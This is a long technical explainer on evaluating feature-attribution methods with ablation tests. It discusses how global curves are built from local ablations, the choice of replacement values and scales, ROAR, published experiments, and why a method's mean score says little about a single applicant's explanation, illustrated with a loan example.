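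*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) extends this to any amount of masking. Models such as RoBERTa learn by guessing hidden words, usually with only 12 or 15 percent of the text hidden, but a deletion test eventually hides all of it. Madsen and colleagues therefore leave half of each training batch intact and mask a random share of the words in the other half, from none to all.

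To check whether the masking worked, they also use a statistical test that compares the network's internal activity on each ablated text with its activity on masked validation texts. A low *p*-value is evidence that the ablated text is unusual, but they acknowledge that a high one doesn't prove the text is normal.

They applied the method to 16 datasets and nine ways of scoring words. Scoring methods that themselves mask words became consistently more faithful. This may be a real improvement, since the model now handles masks properly, but the test also masks words, so some of the advantage could come from the scoring method and the test using the same operation.

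The main drawback is that someone has to train the model to tolerate masking before using it. If a bank trains a second, mask-tolerant model only for the test, it tests that model instead of the one whose prediction it explained to the applicant.

Cai and colleagues try to stay closer to the original network. They keep the highest-scored pixels, remove the rest, and retrain only the final layer, so the layers that extract features from the image don't change. Keeping the top pixels also avoids a problem with removing them, which is that a retrained network can use the pixels with negative scores that stay in the image. A pixel can have a negative score for "kite" because it supports another class more strongly, and still help to identify a kite.

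In experiments by Cai and colleagues on three small image collections, the tests that keep the top pixels consistently ranked integrated gradients above plain and smoothed gradients. Cai and colleagues see this as a sign that the tests work, because theory favours integrated gradients. However, their integrated gradients use the same baseline that defines a missing pixel in the tests, while the other two methods have no baseline, so the ranking partly reflects this match. On a larger transformer, integrated gradients were barely better than random, which they attribute to the straight path along which the method adds up gradients.

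### Repeating the test for one applicant

A local test uses a single explicand, so artefacts caused by the replacement value can't average out across explicands. If blacking out one patch happens to make a scan look malignant, that effect stays in the ablation curve. The tester should therefore repeat the test with several replacement values, chosen before seeing any results. A lender might use the average value, values drawn from all applicants, and values drawn from similar applicants.

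Each set of replacement values needs its own random orders for comparison, because the best and worst possible curves change with the replacement. The lender should report every result, since reporting only the most favourable one would hide any dependence on the replacement. If the explanation beats most random orders each time, its success does not depend on one choice of replacement. If it does well only with the average applicant's values, the lender can still offer it as an answer to "why is my risk above average?", but should disclose that it did well only with those values.

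A poor result with one kind of replacement does not prove the scores wrong, as the loan table with two baselines showed. Before concluding that they are, the tester has to check whether the replacement makes a comparison the applicant cares about and whether the altered inputs resemble the model's training data.

Averaging over many explicands reduces random error, but not error that pushes every curve in the same direction. If the lender uses one random draw for each applicant, high and low draws largely cancel over thousands of curves. But replacing age with zero in the loan model raises each applicant's score by 0.03 for every year of her age. With an average age of 40, that adds about 1.2 to the average score, however many applicants the lender tests.

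## How a global curve is built from many local ablations

A lender that runs the local ablation test on thousands of applicants gets a curve for each one. To compare explanation methods, it usually averages each method's curves into one global curve. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee describe such a global test as "a summary of local ablations", because each explicand loses its features in the order of its own attributions.

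The tester has three choices to make: how to order the features, which values to write over them, and what to measure on the altered inputs. Put the explicands in the rows of a matrix *X*, with one column per feature, and repeat the replacement values in every row of a second matrix *B*. Let *I*ₖ contain a 1 for each row's *k* highest-scored features and a 0 everywhere else. After *k* steps the inputs are

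$$X^{(k)} = X \odot (1 - I_k) + B \odot I_k,$$

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. If the tester measures the model's output, the global curve for *n* explicands is

$$G(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\bigl(X^{(k)}_i\bigr).$$

This form follows the paper's text because the printed formula swaps *I*ₖ and 1 − *I*ₖ, which makes it an insertion test from *k* = 1 onwards.

This example uses the linear loan model, *f* = 0.1 × amount + 0.2 × accounts − 0.03 × age, and three applicants. The baseline and the replacement values both come from the average applicant, who asks for 12 thousand dollars, has four accounts and is 40 years old.

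| Applicant | Amount, accounts, age | Attributions | Positive features in order | Local curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20, 6, 50 | +0.8, +0.4, −0.3 | amount, accounts | 1.7, 0.9, 0.5 |
| B | 14, 8, 30 | +0.2, +0.8, +0.3 | accounts, age, amount | 2.1, 1.3, 1.0, 0.8 |
| C | 10, 4, 30 | −0.2, 0, +0.3 | age | 0.9, 0.6 |

The average output falls from 1.57 to 0.93 after one feature is replaced for each applicant. That feature is the amount for A, the accounts for B and age for C. The fall of 0.63 is therefore the average effect of replacing the feature each explanation ranked first, so the global curve doesn't show which features the model relies on.

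### Curves of different lengths

Applicant A has two positive features, B has three and C has one. After the first step, the tester needs a rule for the curves that have already ended.

| Features replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finished curves keep their last value | 1.57 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Finished curves drop out of the average | 1.57 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Replacement continues with zero and negative scores | 1.57 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

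If finished curves are left out of the average, it rises from 0.75 to 0.80 at the last step, although no applicant's own output rises. This happens because only B is left by then, and her output was higher than A's throughout. In the bottom row, the rise comes from the applicants' own outputs, because the tester has started to replace features with negative attributions. By the third step, all three applicants have the same features as the average applicant, who scores 0.8.

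Keeping the last value is the safest of these rules for a test of positive features, since every point then averages the same people. But it still flattens the tail of the curve as explicands run out of features. It also affects comparisons between methods, because a method that scores more features as positive gets more replacements and so more chances to lower the output. Stopping after the top five features limits this problem but doesn't remove it, as C shows.

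### Averaging before or after computing the area

Once every explicand has a value at every step, it makes no difference whether the tester averages the curves and then computes the area score, or computes an area score for each explicand and then averages those:

$$\sum_k G(k) = \sum_k \frac{1}{n}\sum_i f\bigl(X^{(k)}_i\bigr) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Bigl[\sum_k f\bigl(X^{(k)}_i\bigr)\Bigr] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i A_i.$$

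If finished curves keep their last value, the local sums are 3.6 for A, 5.2 for B and 2.7 for C. Their mean, 3.83, equals the sum of the four points on the global curve. The local mean also equals the global value for the area under straight lines joining the points and for the average fall from the original output, because both measures give each step a fixed weight.

A researcher who publishes a global area score has therefore already computed a local score for every explicand, and could publish those too without further computation. The lender can rebuild the global curve from stored local curves, but not the other way around.

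The equality fails for scores that count replacements until the output crosses a threshold. Suppose two explicands have ten features each and start at log-odds of 4. The first drops to −4 at the first replacement and the second drops to −4 at the ninth, so it takes five replacements on average to push the output below zero. The averaged curve falls to 0 at the first replacement, stays there, and goes below zero at the ninth, which gives a count of nine instead of five. Neither explicand's own curve has the flat stretch at 0.

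Dividing by the original output before averaging also gives a different result from dividing after averaging. In the next example, the two explicands have original outputs of 10 and 1.

| | First explicand | Second explicand | Mean of the two percentages | Total fall ÷ total output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method P | 10 to 5 (50%) | 1 to 0.9 (10%) | 30% | 46% |
| Method Q | 10 to 8 (20%) | 1 to 0.2 (80%) | 50% | 25% |

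Method Q wins if the tester divides before averaging, but method P wins if the tester averages first. Averaging first weights each percentage by the explicand's original output, so the first explicand counts ten times as much as the second. The same thing happens when testers rescale by the best and worst possible orders. I expect a lender that wants a method to work for most applicants would prefer dividing first, because it counts every applicant equally. But a percentage fall means little when the original output is near zero or negative, as log-odds often are.

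### Log-odds or probabilities

Suppose a classifier gives each of two explicands log-odds of 4, a probability of 0.98. Replacing the feature that one explanation method ranks highest lowers both to 2. With another method, the same test lowers one explicand to 0 and leaves the other at 4.

| Log-odds after one replacement | Mean log-odds | Mean probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 and 2 | 2 | 0.88 |
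| 0 and 4 | 2 | 0.74 |

The methods tie on log-odds, but the second looks much better on probability. Reducing the log-odds from 4 to 2 lowers the probability by only 0.10, whereas reducing them from 2 to 0 lowers it by 0.38. If the first method had taken both explicands to 1.9, it would have done better than the second on log-odds but still worse on probability.

For a single explicand at a single step, log-odds and probability always rank two explanations' outputs in the same order, because a higher log-odds means a higher probability. The rankings can differ once outputs are added together, even in a local area score. For example, if one explicand's curve is 4, 2, 2 in log-odds under one explanation and 4, 4, 0 under another, the totals are equal in log-odds but not in probability. Covert and Lee's expectation that the choice of scale matters little is reasonable when most log-odds lie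 between about −1 and 1, where probability rises almost linearly with log-odds, but confident classifiers often produce values well outside that range.

The attributions themselves depend on the scale. Chen, Lundberg and Lee converted log-odds attributions for a tree model into probability attributions and found that the order of the most important features changed. Their conversion multiplies all the scores for one baseline by the same positive number, which preserves their order, but this number differs between baselines, so using several baselines can change the order. An invented explicand with log-odds of 4 and two features, *p* and *q*, shows the effect.

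| | *p* | *q* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compared with a baseline at log-odds 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Compared with a baseline at log-odds 3 | 3 | −2 |
| Average attribution, log-odds | 2 | 0.5 |
| Average attribution, probability | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Each unit of log-odds corresponds to a probability difference of 0.12 relative to the first baseline, but only 0.03 relative to the second, because both outputs are already close to 1. The large score for *p* in the second row therefore reflects only a small change in probability. A tester who ablates by log-odds attributions and then plots probabilities may penalize a correct ranking. Chen, Lundberg and Lee treat mean log-odds as the natural measure for attributions that explain log-odds.

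### Why AUROC has no local version

Some testers measure the model's predictive performance instead of its output, often using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For the loan model, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen applicant who repaid, with ties counting as half. AUROC can't be computed for a single applicant, so there are no local AUROC curves to average.

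AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if ablation lowers every output by 2, AUROC doesn't change, however accurate the explanations were. It can even rank the worse method above the better one, as in this example with two defaulters and two applicants who repaid.

| | Defaulters | Repaid | Mean output | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before ablation | 3, 1 | 2, 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
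| Top feature replaced, first method | 1, −1 | 0, −2 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| Top feature replaced, second method | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

The first method found a feature worth 2 for everybody. The second found a feature worth only 1 for each defaulter and a feature worth nothing for each of the others, but only ablating the second method's features lowers AUROC.

Accuracy splits into local parts, since each explicand contributes a 1 if the model is right and a 0 if it is wrong. But a local accuracy curve only shows when the predicted class changes, so it looks the same whether the output falls from 4 to 0.1 or stays at 4.

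AUROC is still useful for measuring how well a model ranks cases, but even there it can miss a fault. Chen, Lundberg and Lee trained a model to predict mortality from the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), then changed weight from kilograms to pounds for two of the three survey periods in the test data. AUROC fell only from 0.868 to 0.860.

They also report that approximate Shapley values for random models, which have learned nothing, do well on ablation tests that measure output. This is desirable, because an explanation can describe a useless model faithfully. A test based on AUROC could hardly have shown this, since a random model starts with an AUROC near 0.5 and has almost no performance to lose.

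### Explaining the output or the loss

A tester can also measure loss, which is high when the model is confident and wrong, and average it over explicands just like output. However, scores that explain a high output may not explain a high loss. For example, a feature that raises the predicted risk of death lowers the loss for a person who died and raises it for a person who survived.

In a hypothetical group of ten people, a model predicts a 90 percent risk of death for each person, but would predict 50 percent without one particular feature. Nine of the ten die. The feature's output attribution is positive for everyone, but its loss attribution is negative for the nine who die and positive for the survivor. The averages below use the usual logarithmic loss.

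| Feature replaced for | Number of people | Mean loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0 | 0.33 |
| People with a positive output attribution | 10 | 0.69 |
| People with a negative loss attribution | 9 | 0.85 |
| People with a positive loss attribution | 1 | 0.16 |

Ablating by output attributions makes the predictions worse on average, because the ablated features were helpful more often than not. Ablating by loss attributions can make them even worse, or improve them, because these scores depend on the true outcome.

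Chen, Lundberg and Lee found the same pattern in the NHANES mortality model, an ensemble of decision trees trained on data from 1999 to 2008. They took 1,000 explicands from the training data, replaced features with their mean values across the explicands, and tracked the mean loss. The loss rose when they ablated features with either positive or negative output attributions. It rose far more when they ablated features with negative loss attributions, and fell when they ablated those with positive loss attributions.

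Loss attributions did better than output attributions because the test measured the loss, which is what they were meant to explain, so the result doesn't make them more faithful. The fairer comparison is between four ways of computing loss attributions. The paper's own method, G-DeepSHAP, approximates Shapley values by passing scores back through a series of connected models. The others were LIME and two sampling methods for Shapley values, IME and KernelSHAP. G-DeepSHAP did best on the negative features, was close to the best on the positive ones, and ran about a hundred times faster.

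Loss attributions were also better at exposing the error with pounds and kilograms. The output attributions for weight kept their usual shape in the affected years, but the loss attributions clearly showed weight causing wrong predictions among people who died. They did not reveal the error among survivors, because the model predicts a lower risk of death at higher weights and the inflated figures only made its correct predictions more confident.

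A lender could use loss attributions to find out why its model misjudged past applicants, but it can't compute them for a new applicant because nobody yet knows whether she will repay.

### One order for everybody

"Global" can also refer to shared-order ablation, in which the tester removes the same features in the same order from every input. Averaged over applicants A, B and C, the attributions are 0.40 for accounts, 0.27 for the amount and 0.10 for age, so the shared order is accounts, amount, age. For the own-order curve below, the tester also replaces every feature, including those with zero or negative attributions.

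| Features replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each applicant's own order | 1.57 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Shared order | 1.57 | 1.17 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The attributions are exact in both rows. The shared-order curve is higher because no single order matches all three applicants' feature rankings. In a model without interactions, this curve must be higher whenever applicants' top features differ, because removing each person's *k* highest-scored features lowers the average at least as much as removing any common set of *k*. In this model, the drop at each step of the shared-order curve equals the average attribution of the feature removed, so the curve describes particular features, which the average of local curves cannot do.

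Shared-order ablation is the right test for a lender deciding which questions to drop from its application form. It provides little evidence about A's own explanation, because it removed her accounts first, while her explanation ranked the amount first. It can also miss a feature that affects every applicant's output. If a feature raises half of the outputs by 1 and lowers the other half by 1, removing it everywhere leaves the mean output unchanged.

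Performance measures avoid that cancellation. Covert, Lundberg and Lee, in *Supplementary Materials for Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, ask how well a model performs when it has only the features in a set *S*. They define its prediction from those features as

$$f_S(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr],$$

which is the average output over inputs that share the known values. The set *S* is the same for every input, so the resulting importance scores describe the model's performance over a population. In practice, the researchers approximate this average.

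Chen, Lundberg and Lee ran a small test of this kind on the mortality model. They picked the ten people in the training data and the ten in the test data with the highest loss attributions for blood lead, and replaced each person's blood lead value with an average. This affected the loss more in the test data, which they took as part of the reason the model did worse on later surveys. Because they chose people with extreme attributions, the experiment cannot show how much blood lead mattered for a typical person.

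### Removal with retraining

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is a third kind of global test. Hooker and colleagues proposed it in 2019 for image classifiers. It has five steps:

1. Compute attributions for every training and test image, using the original network.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scored pixels in each image.
3. Train a new network on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
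5. Repeat with larger shares.

If the attributions found the informative pixels, the new network should be much less accurate. Chen, Lundberg and Lee cite this benchmark as a precedent for their ablation test, but they never retrain the model.

ROAR removes each image's own top-ranked pixels, then trains a new network on all the altered images together, because a single image isn't enough to train a useful one. The new network's output for one photograph therefore depends on what the attribution method removed from thousands of others, so the test isn't an average of local ablations.

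The test also measures the performance of a different model. Suppose a lender's data contain both monthly and annual income, but its model uses only the monthly figure. Two explanations rank monthly income first. One ranks annual income second, and the other ranks an irrelevant number second, such as the last digit of the applicant's phone number.

| Features replaced | Original model | Retrained model |
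| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly income | Loses all income information | Learns to use annual income |
| Monthly and annual income | No further change | Loses all income information |
| Monthly income and the digit | No further change | Learns to use annual income |

An ordinary ablation test cannot distinguish between the two explanations, and an accurate explanation would score both annual income and the digit at zero. After retraining, the explanation that ranks annual income second scores better, although the lender's model never uses that column. ROAR thus scores explanations that are true to the data above those that are true to the model.

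Retraining adapts the network to images with gaps. This helps when the researcher wants to know which pixels carry information about the class, provided the shape of the gaps doesn't reveal the class.

### Older men, handwritten zeros and home loans

The main ablation tests in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* all average local ablations, but over very different groups.

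The first experiment used an earlier NHANES survey and a neural network that predicts death within 15 years. The researchers grouped people by age and sex and selected the 1,137 older men, aged 62 to 75, in the training data. They explained each man's prediction twice, once with 1,000 randomly chosen people as the baseline and once with other older men. They then replaced features with the older men's average values, in separate runs for positive and negative attributions.

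The scores based on older men did substantially better in both runs. This is partly because being old and male accounts for much of an older man's predicted risk when he is compared with the general population, so the general-population explanations rank these features near the top. Replacing them with the average for older men barely changes them, so those explanations use early steps on features that the test cannot remove.

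Again, the scores do well in a test that uses their own baseline. The paper openly presents the test as a check on whether the attributions identify what distinguishes one older man from the others.

The second experiment tested a model that decides whether a handwritten digit is a zero. The model's neural network extracts features from the image and passes them to an ensemble of decision trees. Each ablation replaced the top 10 percent of positive or negative pixels, about 78 out of 784, with average pixel values. The experiment repeated this on 20 sets of five images, each set including at least one zero, to obtain confidence intervals. G-DeepSHAP beat KernelSHAP and LIME, roughly matched IME, and ran at least ten times faster than all three.

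The "curve" here is a single point in each direction, so the test doesn't check the order of the pixels within the top 10 percent. If a set contains one zero and four other digits, the model should already give four of the five images a low chance of being a zero. That chance may have little room to fall on those images, even if the explanation is excellent. The confidence intervals describe averages over five images, which vary less than single images do.

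The third experiment is closest to the loan applicant's situation. It used the HELOC dataset of applications for home equity lines of credit and a simulated chain of three models. One company's fraud model and another's credit model each produce a score, and a bank's model combines the two scores with its own data to predict whether the applicant will repay. The chain uses 22 original features. The researchers explained the predictions for 1,000 randomly chosen applicants, compared each applicant with 100 random baselines, and replaced the top five positive or negative features.

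G-DeepSHAP was competitive with KernelSHAP and IME, did much better than LIME, and was far faster than all three. It also lets each company compute its part of the explanation without handing over its model. The ablation test still requires the companies to cooperate, because replacing an original feature changes the fraud or credit score, and the company that owns that model has to score the altered applicant again.

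In this experiment, positive attributions favour the applicant because the model predicts repayment rather than risk. The negative run is more relevant to someone who was refused. It replaces the features that counted against her, which should raise the prediction. Neither run tests the 17 features left in place.

Despite these results, the paper doesn't recommend G-DeepSHAP for every lender. The method only approximates Shapley values, and the paper suggests that high-stakes decisions may call for exact methods or for models that people can interpret directly. It considers both alternatives infeasible when several companies keep their models secret.

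## What a good average says about a single prediction

A lender that has compared global curves might assure a rejected applicant that her explanation comes from the method with the best average score. This justifies her trust only if the method also did well on her application and a good ablation score means that the explanation is right. Interactions between features, the choice of replacement values and the curve's failure to reflect the size of the scores given to features all weaken the link between a good ablation score and a right explanation. Even if the ablation test is perfect, the method with the best average can do badly on her application.

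The best method in a comparison may still be a poor one. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) compares methods by their insertion and deletion scores, averaged over several datasets. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and another method, MAPLE, had lower average insertion scores than a random baseline. A lender choosing between only these two would still rank one above the other.

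### A precise mean and an uncertain case

Suppose the lender tests methods A and B on the same 1,000 applicants, with a score for which higher is better. A scores 0.5 higher on average, and the differences between the two methods have a standard deviation of 2. The standard deviation describes how much the difference varies from one applicant to the next. The standard error describes how far the average itself is likely to be off:

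$$\text{standard error} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 0.063.$$

The gap of 0.5 is about 7.9 standard errors, so luck in the choice of applicants can't plausibly explain it. Yet if the differences follow a normal distribution, with Φ as its cumulative probability, the share of applicants for whom A does better is only

$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.5}{2}\right) \approx 0.60.$$

With 100,000 applicants, the mean difference would be 79 standard errors, and A would still do better for 60 percent of them. The 95 percent confidence interval for the mean difference, based on 1,000 applicants, is 0.38 to 0.62. For 95 percent of individual applicants, the difference falls between −3.4 and 4.4.

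The win rate of 60 percent depends on the distribution being normal. The three cases below have the same mean, the same standard deviation and therefore the same standard error.

| How A compares with B | Mean difference | Standard deviation | A wins for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Differences follow a normal distribution | 0.5 | 2 | 60% |
| 6.5 better for a tenth of applicants, 0.17 worse for the rest | 0.5 | 2 | 10% |
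| 1.17 better for nine tenths of applicants, 5.5 worse for the rest | 0.5 | 2 | 90% |

In the second case, the method with the better average gives nine applicants out of ten a slightly worse explanation. In the third, an applicant will probably get a good explanation from A but could get a very bad one.

Readers often assume that a precisely estimated mean makes individual outcomes predictable. In two experiments reported in *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects* (2020), people who saw 95 percent confidence intervals overestimated a treatment's effect and were willing to pay more for the treatment, compared with people who saw 95 percent prediction intervals, which show the range of individual outcomes. Zhang, Heck and colleagues, in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, found in three preregistered experiments that even experts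 confuse uncertainty about a mean with variation in individual outcomes. A thin confidence band around a global curve can lead readers to make the same mistake.

### Different curves behind one average

If one method lowers every applicant's log-odds by 2 at the first step, and another lowers half of them by 4 and the rest not at all, both have a global average of 2 at that step. The second method found nothing for half of the applicants, but more data would not separate the two averages.

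The shape of the curve can mislead in the same way. Here are the outputs for four invented applicants, each with four features to replace.

| Features replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First applicant | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second applicant | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third applicant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth applicant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

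The average declines steadily, as if each feature contributed a quarter of the output, but each applicant's output collapses at a single step. Four applicants whose outputs fell by 0.25 at every step would have the same global curve. Their local area scores would differ from those in the table, because each applicant's outputs would sum to 2.5, whereas the sums in the table range from 1 to 4.

Psychologists have long known about this problem because they average learning curves. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* cites Estes's warning that a mean curve could arise from an infinite variety of individual curves. In rule learning, people may discover the rule suddenly but at different times, so the group appears to improve gradually. *Slow or sudden*, a review of animal learning, likewise argues that averaging over animals obscures how quickly many of them go from naïve to expert.

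### What a mean does guarantee

A mean limits the number of bad results if the score has a known maximum. Suppose every explanation scores between 0 and 1 and the mean is 0.9, so that the average shortfall from a perfect score is 0.1. Any explanation that scores 0.5 or less has a shortfall of at least 0.5. The share of such explanations can therefore be at most 0.1/0.5, or 20 percent. More generally, for any threshold *t* below 1,

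$$\text{share scoring } t \text{ or less} \le \frac{1-\text{mean}}{1-t}.$$

The limit can be reached, since the mean is 0.9 if 80 percent of explicands score 1 and the other 20 percent score 0.5. With a mean of 0.6, up to 80 percent could score 0.5 or less, so the guarantee is useful only when the mean is high.

Knowing the standard deviation helps limit how many scores can be far below the mean. If the mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.1, a score of 0.5 is four standard deviations below the mean, and by Cantelli's inequality at most 1/(1 + 4²), or about 6 percent, of scores can be that low. The comparison of A and B guarantees much less if the differences aren't assumed to follow a normal distribution. With a mean difference of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, the same inequality guarantees only that A wins for at least about 6 percent of applicants.

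The mean gives no such limit for falls in log-odds, because they have no maximum. A few very large falls can keep the mean high, no matter how many of the other explanations produced no fall.

These limits also apply to the group as a whole, and an applicant may differ from the group in ways the lender can see. Suppose 900 applicants score 0.95 and the 100 with short credit histories score 0.45. The mean is 0.9 and only 10 percent score below 0.5, well within the limit, but that 10 percent includes every applicant with a short credit history.

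### Agreement from one image to the next

Experiments are needed to show how often the method that is best on average is also best on a given input. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) raised this question early, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They distinguish the fidelity of an explanation method from that of an individual explanation, and note that the usual measures assess the method, although people making decisions often care about the individual explanation.

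They explained the predictions of one neural network on all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 with four methods: plain gradients, gradient × input, deep Taylor decomposition and a version of SHAP for neural networks. As a control, they added an edge detector, which highlights outlines in the image and ignores the network. They then replaced up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels, either with the average colour or with random colours, and computed the average fall in output. The confidence intervals for the means were very narrow, but the scores varied widely between images. Earlier papers had reported only the means.

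To measure agreement, they treated each image as a rater and the order of the methods' scores on that image as its ranking. Krippendorff's α, a statistic normally used for human raters, is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement between rankings and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking and 0 means that the rankings are random.

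With two methods and many images, α equals (2*w* − 1)², where *w* is the share of images on which a given method wins. Researchers often call agreement unreliable when α is below 0.65, which corresponds to a win rate of about 90 percent. In the lender's comparison of A and B, the win rate is 60 percent, so α is only 0.04.

The table shows the values that Tomsett and colleagues found when they replaced 100 pixels, most relevant first.

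| Methods ranked | Replaced with average colour | Replaced with random colours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four methods and the edge detector | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Four methods only | 0.37 | 0.13 |

None comes near 0.65. Agreement was even lower with fewer replacements. When 20 pixels were replaced, the four methods reached 0.19 with the average colour and 0.07 with random colours. Which method did best on average also depended on the replacement. Gradient × input came first with the average colour and SHAP with random colours.

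Tomsett and colleagues conclude that global scores are an unreliable guide to how the methods will rank on a future image. That is right for a single image, but the averages themselves are reliable in that another 10,000 images of the same kind would produce almost the same means. Tomsett and colleagues present the study as an illustration, since it covers only one network.

A low α does not necessarily mean that the test is faulty either. If one method describes some predictions better and another method describes others better, a measure that always ranked the same one first would be wrong. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) argues, however, that a measure should ideally rank the methods identically on every image, because that makes it easier to pick one for future use. Agreement also falls when two methods are almost equally good, in which case it hardly matters which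 one ranks first. The edge detector raised α in the table because its results were consistently worse.

Some of the variation in scores has nothing to do with the explanations. Tomsett and colleagues found that images with a large fall under one method tended to have a large fall under the others, with average correlations between methods of 0.47 to 0.67. Such images may be easy to disrupt. A lender should therefore subtract B's score from A's for each applicant before computing the spread, as in the example above, to cancel out the variation the two scores share.

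### The same contest on other data

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* extended this work to 14 attribution methods and eight image datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. Most measures again had a low α. Agreement was highest on the two simplest datasets, of handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, but it didn't steadily decline as images got larger.

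The study also reports win rates for two closely related methods. DeepLIFT compares a network's activity on the explicand with its activity on a baseline. DeepSHAP builds on it by using many baselines, and takes much more computation. Their averages looked very similar on all the datasets, but on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, DeepSHAP won on 60 to 80 percent of images by most measures. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10, and on handwritten digits DeepLIFT won on a majority of images by almost every measure. A lender could reasonably decide that a 60 percent win rate doesn't justify the extra computation.

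For comparisons with random attributions, the study reports Cohen's *d*, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. For A and B, this is 0.25. Unlike the number of standard errors, it does not grow with the number of explicands, so it is a better guide to individual cases. The published values are hard to use that way because the study rescales them so that the best method on each measure gets a 1. A method with a 1 might beat random attributions on nearly every image or on only slightly more than half.

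*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) ranked eight methods by their ablation areas, using six models, four datasets and two removal orders. The rankings changed noticeably between models and between datasets but stayed consistent across training stages of one model. A lender could probably keep its method after training its model a little more, but should repeat the comparison when it adopts a different kind of model.

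### Right and wrong predictions

Testing only correctly classified images leaves out wrong predictions, where people may need an explanation most. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) look at both correct and wrong predictions in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*. They trained a logistic regression and two types of tree ensemble on each of 32 datasets. From each dataset they chose, where possible, five cases per class that all three models got right and five that all three got wrong. They explained these predictions with LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation, a form of occlusion.

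One of their measures is an ablation area between 0 and 1, where lower is better. They group the results by the models' F1-score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms. The table gives the minimum, mean and maximum area for models with F1-scores between 80 and 85 percent.

| Method | All models right | All models wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 0.367, 0.446, 0.565 | 0.313, 0.446, 0.626 |
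| Kernel SHAP | 0.376, 0.448, 0.585 | 0.328, 0.446, 0.682 |
| Feature ablation | 0.354, 0.440, 0.594 | 0.337, 0.448, 0.680 |

The means are almost identical, but the results were more spread out when the models were wrong. This pattern did not always hold, as the range for LIME was narrower for wrong predictions when F1-scores were between 90 and 95 percent. Still, groups with similar means can differ in spread.

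The paper's other faithfulness measure is the correlation between the attributions and the changes in output when the tester perturbs the features. For LIME, the average correlation was lower for wrong predictions than for correct ones in eight of the ten F1 groups. In the top group, it was higher for wrong predictions, at 0.50 compared with 0.25. The ranges were also very wide. For models with F1-scores between 65 and 70 percent, LIME's correlation on correct predictions averaged 0.18 but ranged from −0.34 to 0.98.

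Pereira and colleagues describe these extremes as a summary of samples in one place and as a summary across models in another. If they are extremes of model averages, individual cases must vary at least as much. With so few cases per class, small differences between the means for right and wrong predictions deserve little weight.

### The case for averages

Averages still help the lender choose a method, because it has to choose before it knows who will apply. If each unit of score is equally valuable for every applicant, the method with the highest mean does the most good in total. A high mean also rules out faults that would spoil most explanations, such as software that reverses the signs of the scores.

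Averages also damp noise, so they can add information about one applicant that her own curve lacks. Suppose half of the variance in the measured differences between A and B comes from random replacement values, and both the noise and the true differences follow normal distributions. If the lender measures a difference of −1 for one applicant, part of that is probably noise. The best estimate of her true difference is −0.25, halfway between −1 and the overall mean of 0.5.

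The average becomes less useful for judging a single prediction as the local measurement improves. If the lender repeats her test ten times and the mean result is still −1, the best estimate becomes −0.86. With fixed replacement values there is no sampling noise, so the average adds no information about that test beyond her own area score.

We can also use repeated measurements to estimate how much of the spread between explicands is real. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* repeated the sensitivity-*n* measurement 100 times on each of 256 images and compared the variation within images with the total variation. Noise accounted for a much smaller share when the test removed whole segments of the image instead of scattered pixels, especially on large photographs. In the lender's example, if half the variance is noise, A is truly better for 64 percent of applicants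 instead of 60.

The strongest objection to choosing a method by its mean is ethical. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the rule for combining many comparisons into one number needs its own justification. They discuss comparisons for a single input, but the argument also applies to averages over applicants. An excellent adverse action notice to one applicant does not make up for a misleading notice to another. A lender might therefore prefer the method whose worst tenth of explanations is least bad, even if its mean is slightly lower.

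The lender could also run both methods and keep whichever scores better for each applicant. If the differences are normally distributed and free of noise, this beats B by an average of 1.07, compared with 0.5 for always using A. However, the scores are no longer independent evidence for the explanations, because the lender used them to pick the explanations.

### What to report beside the mean

For the comparison between A and B with normal differences, the lender could publish the following and send each applicant the last row.

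| Figure | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Mean difference, with standard error | 0.5 (0.06) |
| 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles | −2.1, 0.5, 3.1 |
| Share of applicants for whom A wins | 60% |
| This applicant's difference | −1.4, at the 17th percentile |

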